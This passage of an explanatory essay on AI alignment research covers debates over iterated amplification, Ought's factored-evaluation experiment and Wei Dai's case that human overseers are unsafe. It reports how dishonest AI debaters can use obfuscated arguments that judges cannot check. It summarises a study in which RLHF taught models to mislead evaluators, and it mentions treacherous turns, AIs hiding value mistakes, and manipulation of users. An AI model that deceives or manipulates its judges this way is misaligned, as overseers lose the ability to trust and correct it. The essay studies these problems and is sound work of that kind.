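Dai and Saunders both wanted experiments. Dai sent the post to Andreas Stuhlmüller at Ought, an organisation studying whether people who each see a small part of a problem can solve it together. Stuhlmüller and Saunders were among the researchers on an experiment with human participants and film reviews by Roger Ebert (Ought, 2020).

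An expert read a whole review and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, even if it was false, using smaller claims and quotations. A second expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Each judge saw one step and estimated how likely it was to hold, and the group accepted a claim only if every step passed. Ought analysed 49 claims, 24 of them true, using 2,722 judgments.

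| What the judges evaluated | Claims classified correctly | True claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 55% | 8% |
| The claim with quotations | 65% | 36% |
| The claim with smaller claims and quotations | 69% | 42% |

Splitting the argument helped a little, since judges who saw only the claim were more or less guessing. But Ought chose the rules for combining judgments after seeing the data, and separately for each row. Under two other sets of rules, accuracy on the longest arguments was 59% and 55%. The experiment also did not show that the longest arguments worked better than quotations alone.

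The mistakes are more informative than the averages. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats", meaning that they were immature people in their twenties. Anyone who read the whole review could tell, partly because one character was a college graduate, but the evidence was too scattered for any short quotation to correct the impression. In another review, a paragraph was clearly favourable although no single sentence in it revealed much about the film's quality.

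Dai predicted these losses, and they occurred even though the judges, unlike Christiano's impoverished overseer, could bring a normal understanding of English to each piece. But the arguments had only a few steps, and Ought expected larger arguments to convey more of the context.

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a human picks the winner. Geoffrey Irving, who helped to invent the method, told Quanta Magazine that it "became a variant" of Christiano's work on splitting questions, because successive arguments break a large question into smaller ones. At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano tested debate on physics questions with human debaters and judges. *Debate update* (2020) reports that they fixed several ways to cheat, such as evasive answers and shifting definitions, but could not fix obfuscated arguments, their term for long arguments with a fatal error that neither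 debater can locate. Better judges and larger arguments would not remove this problem.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the idea with a very large number that is known not to be prime. An honest debater can prove this with a standard test. A dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that the large number has no prime factor below X and none above it. At least one of these claims is false, but an honest opponent who could reliably tell which one could also factor the number, and nobody knows how to do that in a reasonable time. They did not expect this particular case to defeat debate, because the two arguments look so different. But for every physics question they studied, they found they could construct a misleading argument that resembled an honest one.

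Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is wrong. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will find the error 2% of the time. Otherwise the judge sees 20 sound steps, just as in an honest argument. The honest debater can say there must be a mistake somewhere, but a dishonest debater can say the same about an honest argument.

Barnes and Christiano thought this might also be a limitation of IDA, and their explanation supports Dai's starting point. Experts are often right to be confident in an answer they couldn't justify to a layperson in steps the layperson can check. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts they formed by seeing many cases. To supervise AI systems that make such decisions, Barnes and Christiano suggested either finding a restricted class of arguments in which debaters can reliably locate errors, or trusting what a model has learned from its training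 data. The second option relies on the kind of black box Slepnev warned about.

Theorists have made some progress on the first option. In 2025 Irving and two colleagues proposed rules for debate under which an honest debater needs about as much computation as a dishonest one. Their guarantee applies only to stable arguments, roughly those whose conclusions survive small errors about individual steps. It does not help with knowledge that an expert can't put into steps. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) still treats supervising models smarter than people as an open research question.

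## The human overseer as an unsafe component

Christiano wanted to show the overseer only small questions because larger ones might corrupt a person's judgment. Dai had doubted for years that human judgment was safe to begin with. If Dai is right, basing a powerful AI on a human overseer would be risky even if the overseer kept all their know-how.

### Human philosophers as a black box

Nearly five years before Slepnev's post, Dai used the term "black box" for people's minds in *Three Approaches to “Friendliness”* (2013). Dai's post considers an AI powerful enough to decide what happens to the universe. To decide well, the AI would need answers to many philosophical questions, such as what is valuable and which beings are conscious. Philosophers have not settled these questions, and Dai saw three ways to deal with that.

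Suppose an AI has to decide whether it may copy a person and delete the original. The builders of a *normative AI* would have solved this and every other such problem in advance and written the answers into the program. A *black-box metaphilosophical AI* would use the minds of human philosophers to work out the answer, although its builders would not understand what the philosophers were doing. A *white-box metaphilosophical AI* would run an algorithm for doing philosophy, which its builders could write only after making a great deal of progress in metaphilosophy, the study of what philosophy is and how it advances.

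Dai's example of a black-box design was Christiano's version of indirect normativity, which defines an AI's goal as whatever a person would conclude after thinking for a very long time in ideal conditions. Like Slepnev later, Dai thought that something nobody understands is hard to test or debug. He also thought the AI would gain its abilities in the wrong order. It would need superhuman power to work out what the person would conclude, so a weak version would produce no philosophy worth testing, and one strong enough to do so might cause a disaster first.

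Dai was not hopeful about the alternatives. The builders of a normative AI would have to foresee every philosophical problem until the end of the universe. The white-box approach seemed the most promising, mostly because few people had tried it and failed. Dai concluded that people probably couldn't solve these problems with high confidence until they became significantly smarter.

In the discussion, Slepnev would have been happy with something more modest, an AI that improved life on Earth and left people the option of expanding into space later. Dai asked how such an AI would stop people from doing terrible things once they left. Slepnev came to agree with another commenter that the AI would need power only over people, not over the whole universe. It would still need some view of what counts as terrible.

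Another commenter thought a box made of people was less mysterious than Dai suggested. The commenter argued that engineers could first learn to run copies of human brains on computers and test those copies in the usual way. The AI would only have to protect the copied philosophers and act on their conclusions, and its builders could test this behavior beforehand with simpler boxes. Dai replied that in Christiano's version the AI would have to develop the copies itself. He also doubted there was time to wait, because he thought AI loosely based on the brain would probably arrive before accurate copies.

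In a separate discussion, Christiano denied that his designs needed superhuman ability before anyone could test them. He asked Dai to imagine being the AI, with a superintelligent alien as overseer. Christiano argued that Dai could serve the alien fairly well without sharing its philosophy, by avoiding anything it would find terrible and keeping it in control. Dai agreed, as long as the alien remained more intelligent than he was. If it trusted him enough to make him smarter than itself, he might decide that his model of its values was good enough to act on without asking. A subtle mistake in the model could then be disastrous, and the alien would have had no warning from his earlier good behaviour.

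Christiano answered that each AI would have a predecessor almost as intelligent, which could look for flaws before the new AI could exploit them. He thought this would fail badly only if the predecessor joined in, as in a treacherous turn, and he saw no reason to expect that from his preferred design. Dai distrusted such arguments in general and would have switched on a black-box AI only under time pressure. Christiano partly agreed, saying that with unlimited time he would have people think for a very long while without any AI. But he considered normative AI more dangerous, because a mistake in its values would give it a reason to hide the mistake. He saw the black-box approach as a way to enhance human thinking, which is close to what Dai had wanted to do first.

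IDA deals with the objection about order quite well, because a human takes part from the first round and no AI has to become superhuman before it can consult a human. But the human is still a black box, and the whole process starts from their judgment.

### An induction with an untested starting point

Dai returned to the subject in December 2018, in two short posts that later won an award from the AI Alignment Prize. He argued that many AI safety problems have human counterparts, which he called human safety problems. He concluded that designers should not assume that people are safe and then try to prove, step by step, that the AIs those people train are safe too.

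In another discussion that year, Dai suggested thinking of a human as a badly designed AI with tangled code that nobody understands. This AI is full of security holes, is confused about its own goals, and is safe only in the sense that it has passed certain tests on a very narrow range of inputs. Slepnev had said much the same about a learned imitation of human values, so by his standard the human isn't trustworthy either.

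Let D(0) be the situations in which people have shown reasonably good judgment, and D(n) the situations that the overseer, H, faces in round n. The induction requires H to judge well in every D(n), but the evidence covers only D(0). Later rounds may involve technologies that nobody has lived with, or arguments that no human could have invented. Moving from D(0) to D(n) is a distributional shift, a change between the situations a system was tested on and those it later encounters. Perfect training doesn't help, because it also preserves H's mistakes. At best, the induction shows that A(n) is about as safe as H would be in the same position.

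Christiano tries to keep every D(n) inside D(0) by using small, common questions. Dai pointed out that the AI would then need considerable skill to break a dangerous question into smaller ones that the human could safely handle, and to infer from the replies what the human would have said about the original. If it did this badly, it might corrupt the human or draw the wrong conclusion. Christiano might classify that as a failure of competence, but it could still remove the check on the AI.

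Dai, in *Two Neglected Problems in Human-AI Safety* (2018), described how a well-meaning AI could corrupt people by accident. It might give them so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. It might invent something much more addictive than video games. It might search for what people most want and find the equivalent of an adversarial example, an option that appeals strongly to them for bad reasons. If people asked it for moral arguments, it might give them ones that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

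Others might corrupt people on purpose, and Dai thought attackers would have an advantage. Someone training an AI to manipulate people can easily measure whether the targets have changed their minds. Training an AI to protect people is harder because it requires distinguishing manipulation from useful information, and nobody knows exactly how to do that. Cutting off all contact with others would prevent manipulation, but it would also stop people from learning from one another.

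### Evidence on human judges

An experiment on ordinary training methods supports part of this. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2025), Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained models to produce answers that evaluators would approve of, without telling them to mislead anyone. People then had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct. The training made the models more convincing, but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for questions on long texts and 18 points for programming problems.

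Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) studied deliberate persuasion in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, testing 19 models on 707 political issues in experiments with almost 77,000 people. Models became up to 51% more persuasive with extra training and up to 27% more persuasive with different instructions. Where these methods increased persuasion, they also tended to make the models' claims less accurate.

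This fits Dai's point that persuasion is easy to train because success is easy to measure. But changing someone's opinion about a policy is much less serious than corrupting their values, and neither experiment shows that defence is hopeless. The judges in the first experiment were short of time and had no AI to help them, whereas IDA gives its overseer many assistants. But those assistants are copies of the current model, so if training has taught it to be convincing, their help may have the same fault.

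### Gut feeling or reflection

Dai had listed moral and philosophical reflection among people's built-in safety mechanisms. Slepnev replied that he felt the opposite way, because reflection can lead anywhere and low-level instincts stop it. For example, a person might have a grand theory of society that requires killing a whole class of people, but also a gut feeling that killing so many people is wrong.

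Dai answered that gut feelings were also trained on a narrow range of cases. He asked Slepnev to imagine playing a game on a very powerful computer and discovering that it had accidentally evolved creatures that seemed sentient. Dai asked whether it would be all right to shut the game down, and whether the answer would change if the player saved it first but never meant to resume it, or if identical creatures were living in many other copies of the game, some of which would run forever. Keeping the game running could also be a mistake, because the computer might use up resources that could have created more value elsewhere.

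The example shows that instinct can fail to give guidance, but that does not make reflection any safer. Someone could reason carefully about the creatures and still reach a monstrous conclusion. Dai agreed that reflection goes wrong fairly often, and saw no option but to get better at it. He later suggested that instinct and deliberate reasoning should act as checks on each other. That seems right for familiar cases such as mass killing, where gut feelings are based on a lot of experience. For the creatures in the game, the player has little to rely on except reasoning that nobody knows how to check.

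Dai's own proposal was to give the AI a goal based on idealised humans. These might be copies of people living in a safe virtual environment, who would meet strange ideas only when they felt ready. Simulating them would take too much computing power at first, so the AI would begin by learning from real people. If the real people became corrupted, it could eventually stop relying on them and work out what the idealised ones would want.

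Rohin Shah, who wrote a newsletter summarising alignment research, worried that such sheltered people would be poor judges of situations they had never been in. He gave the example of the writer Christopher Hitchens, who considered waterboarding acceptable until he underwent it. Dai replied that idealised people could also choose to have the experience, at their own pace, and Shah withdrew the objection. In the same discussion, Christiano mentioned a different objection that Slepnev had raised, which was that an idealised human might conclude that they were probably in a simulation and might therefore behave differently.

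### The overseer and the user

Shah hoped to train the people who supervise AIs not to have human safety problems. Christiano replied that people play two roles in IDA, and each needs its own remedies. The overseer supplies examples of corrigible reasoning, because nobody can yet write down what such reasoning consists of, while the user only receives the finished AI's help. Christiano usually imagined the overseer as something like an engineer at Google and the user as a visitor to its website.

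He agreed that IDA has to deal with the overseer's safety problems. Developers could train overseers better, and use them in ways that would withstand whatever faults remained. A good enough theory of reasoning might even remove the need for them. None of this works for users, because replacing a user with a trained supervisor would give the AI someone else's wishes to serve. Christiano suggested other measures for them:

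- Researchers could study how people deliberate well and what corrupts their values.
- Developers could build AIs that are better at helping people to clarify what they want.
- Designers of technologies that might manipulate people could choose safer default settings.
- People known for their wisdom could gain more influence.

Dai found the distinction important but asked how it fitted Christiano's account of corrigibility, in which one person seemed to fill both roles. Christiano explained that the overseer trains the system to answer questions such as what an agent should do to be corrigible to Alice, a customer. Dai wondered whether "corrigible" was still the right word, since Google would not let Alice modify the agent or use it to hack into a bank. He described such an agent as helpful within the limits of company policy.

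Distinguishing the overseer from the user makes the problem with the overseer more manageable, because a company can select and train a few hundred overseers and limit what they see. But the user lives in the world that AI changes, and neither small questions nor careful training can protect them from those changes.

Christiano also had a narrower aim than Dai. He called an AI aligned with a person if it is trying to do what that person wants, even if it is mistaken about what they want or how to achieve it. Dai objected that this moved some crucial and urgent problems out of alignment and into competence. Christiano tentatively expected the total harm from philosophical mistakes to be modest over the next century or so of subjective time, and thought Dai overestimated how much more AI would help technology than philosophy. If he is right, it makes sense to solve alignment first, since people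 could then have competent help with the other problems. Dai worried that people's values might already have changed by then.

Shah explained that he had meant only the overseers. Once trained, they would be cautious about anything with a large impact, and the AIs would learn caution from them. Dai feared that the position itself might corrupt overseers with so much power. Shah thought this could be a serious problem, but not necessarily a fatal one.

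For the rest, Shah relied on coordination. People could agree to delay drastic steps, such as settling space, until they had thought properly about what they wanted. Dai asked why the same optimism did not make alignment research unnecessary, since people could also agree to delay AI. Shah answered that it is easier to set rules for new things than to stop something already under way. But the rules would also have to cover AIs that are aligned with someone, since an AI aligned with Alice may help her manipulate Bob if she can gain by it.

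### Can an AI learn philosophy by imitation?

Another way to compensate for people's limits is to train an AI to do philosophy better than they can. In *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* (2019), Dai connects philosophy with distributional shift. People sometimes notice that a question lies outside their experience, feel confused, and reason about it instead of answering at once. This may be a general way to handle unfamiliar situations, but it is very slow, and nobody knows when they have reached the right answer.

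Dai divides philosophical reasoning into three parts: proposing ideas and arguments, judging existing ones, and changing internally in response, which affects how a person does the first two. Developers might be able to train a model to judge arguments, but there are few examples of people inventing new ones, and nobody can observe the internal changes. Even if the model seemed to reason well, nobody could know that it would reach the same conclusions as people in the long run. This is Slepnev's objection to behavioural imitation, applied to people who haven't finished reasoning.

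One commenter suggested building many models of philosophical reasoning and checking whether they still agreed with each other and with people as they improved. Dai replied that they might all fail on kinds of problems nobody had discovered yet. Shah was more hopeful, partly because a lot of philosophical writing is available for training. Dai pointed out that scientists can also test ideas by experiment, so mistakes in science are easier to catch. Shah accepted that it was risky to count on AI acquiring philosophical ability when nobody understood how people had acquired it.

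The question is still open. Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), acknowledges that philosophical answers generally can't be verified but thinks AI is reasonably likely to do good philosophy. Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, suggests that defending people against AI persuasion may require solving metaphilosophy, which could take decades. *A conflict between AI alignment and philosophical competence* points out that if a corrigible AI became better at philosophy than its overseers, it would often have to accept correction from people who were wrong about very important matters.

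### From unsafe overseers to unsafe builders

By November 2025, Dai saw much of his work as an attempt to make neglected problems understandable to others. *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists IDA and corrigibility among the ideas he had criticised, and has a separate heading for dangers that arise from human nature and AI design together. Dai explains in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* that this work matters because company leaders and governments are unlikely to release an AI until someone appears to have solved the problems they understand, but may go ahead despite problems they can't see. One reader of the 2025 list had lost faith in persuading such people, believing that markets and governments would adopt only the parts of alignment research that served their own interests.

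Dai (2026), in *The Long (Self-)Correction*, goes further and argues that humans cannot safely be "builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs". He lists flaws including poor philosophy and strategy, overconfidence about both, a strong desire for status, and vulnerability to flattery and plausible arguments. In 2013 he had hoped that smarter humans could solve the philosophical problems, but he now considers the flaws hard to fix even with intelligence enhancement or help from AI. He wants people to postpone extremely powerful technologies while they try to correct these flaws, a long process that may not succeed.

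This argument is weaker than it seems as an objection to IDA in particular, because every proposal in the dispute, including Dai's, relies on human judgment somewhere. If people are too flawed to oversee an AI, they may also be too flawed to recognise a correct theory of philosophy or to design an environment for idealised humans. The argument is a better reason to delay than to prefer another design, though delay has its own drawbacks if others continue to build AI.

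A commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* also raised doubts about the list, arguing that treating morality as a research problem with a hidden answer was a mistake, since moral rules evolved because they helped groups cooperate. The commenter also thought that removing status could be harmful because it motivates much of what people do, and that the real obstacle was poor coordination.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who had proposed a similar period of thought called the Long Reflection, was sympathetic but wasn't sure how to give a clear meaning to the claim that humans are bad at philosophy. About three thousand years of moral progress under difficult conditions encouraged him, and he would ideally give the process thousands more years. Ord and Dai both want this period of thought to happen before anyone builds superintelligent AI. Ord would first make the world secure against catastrophe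 and then let people think. But Dai doubts the world can be secure while the people doing the thinking still have these flaws, because they might settle on a wrong answer or stop too early out of overconfidence.
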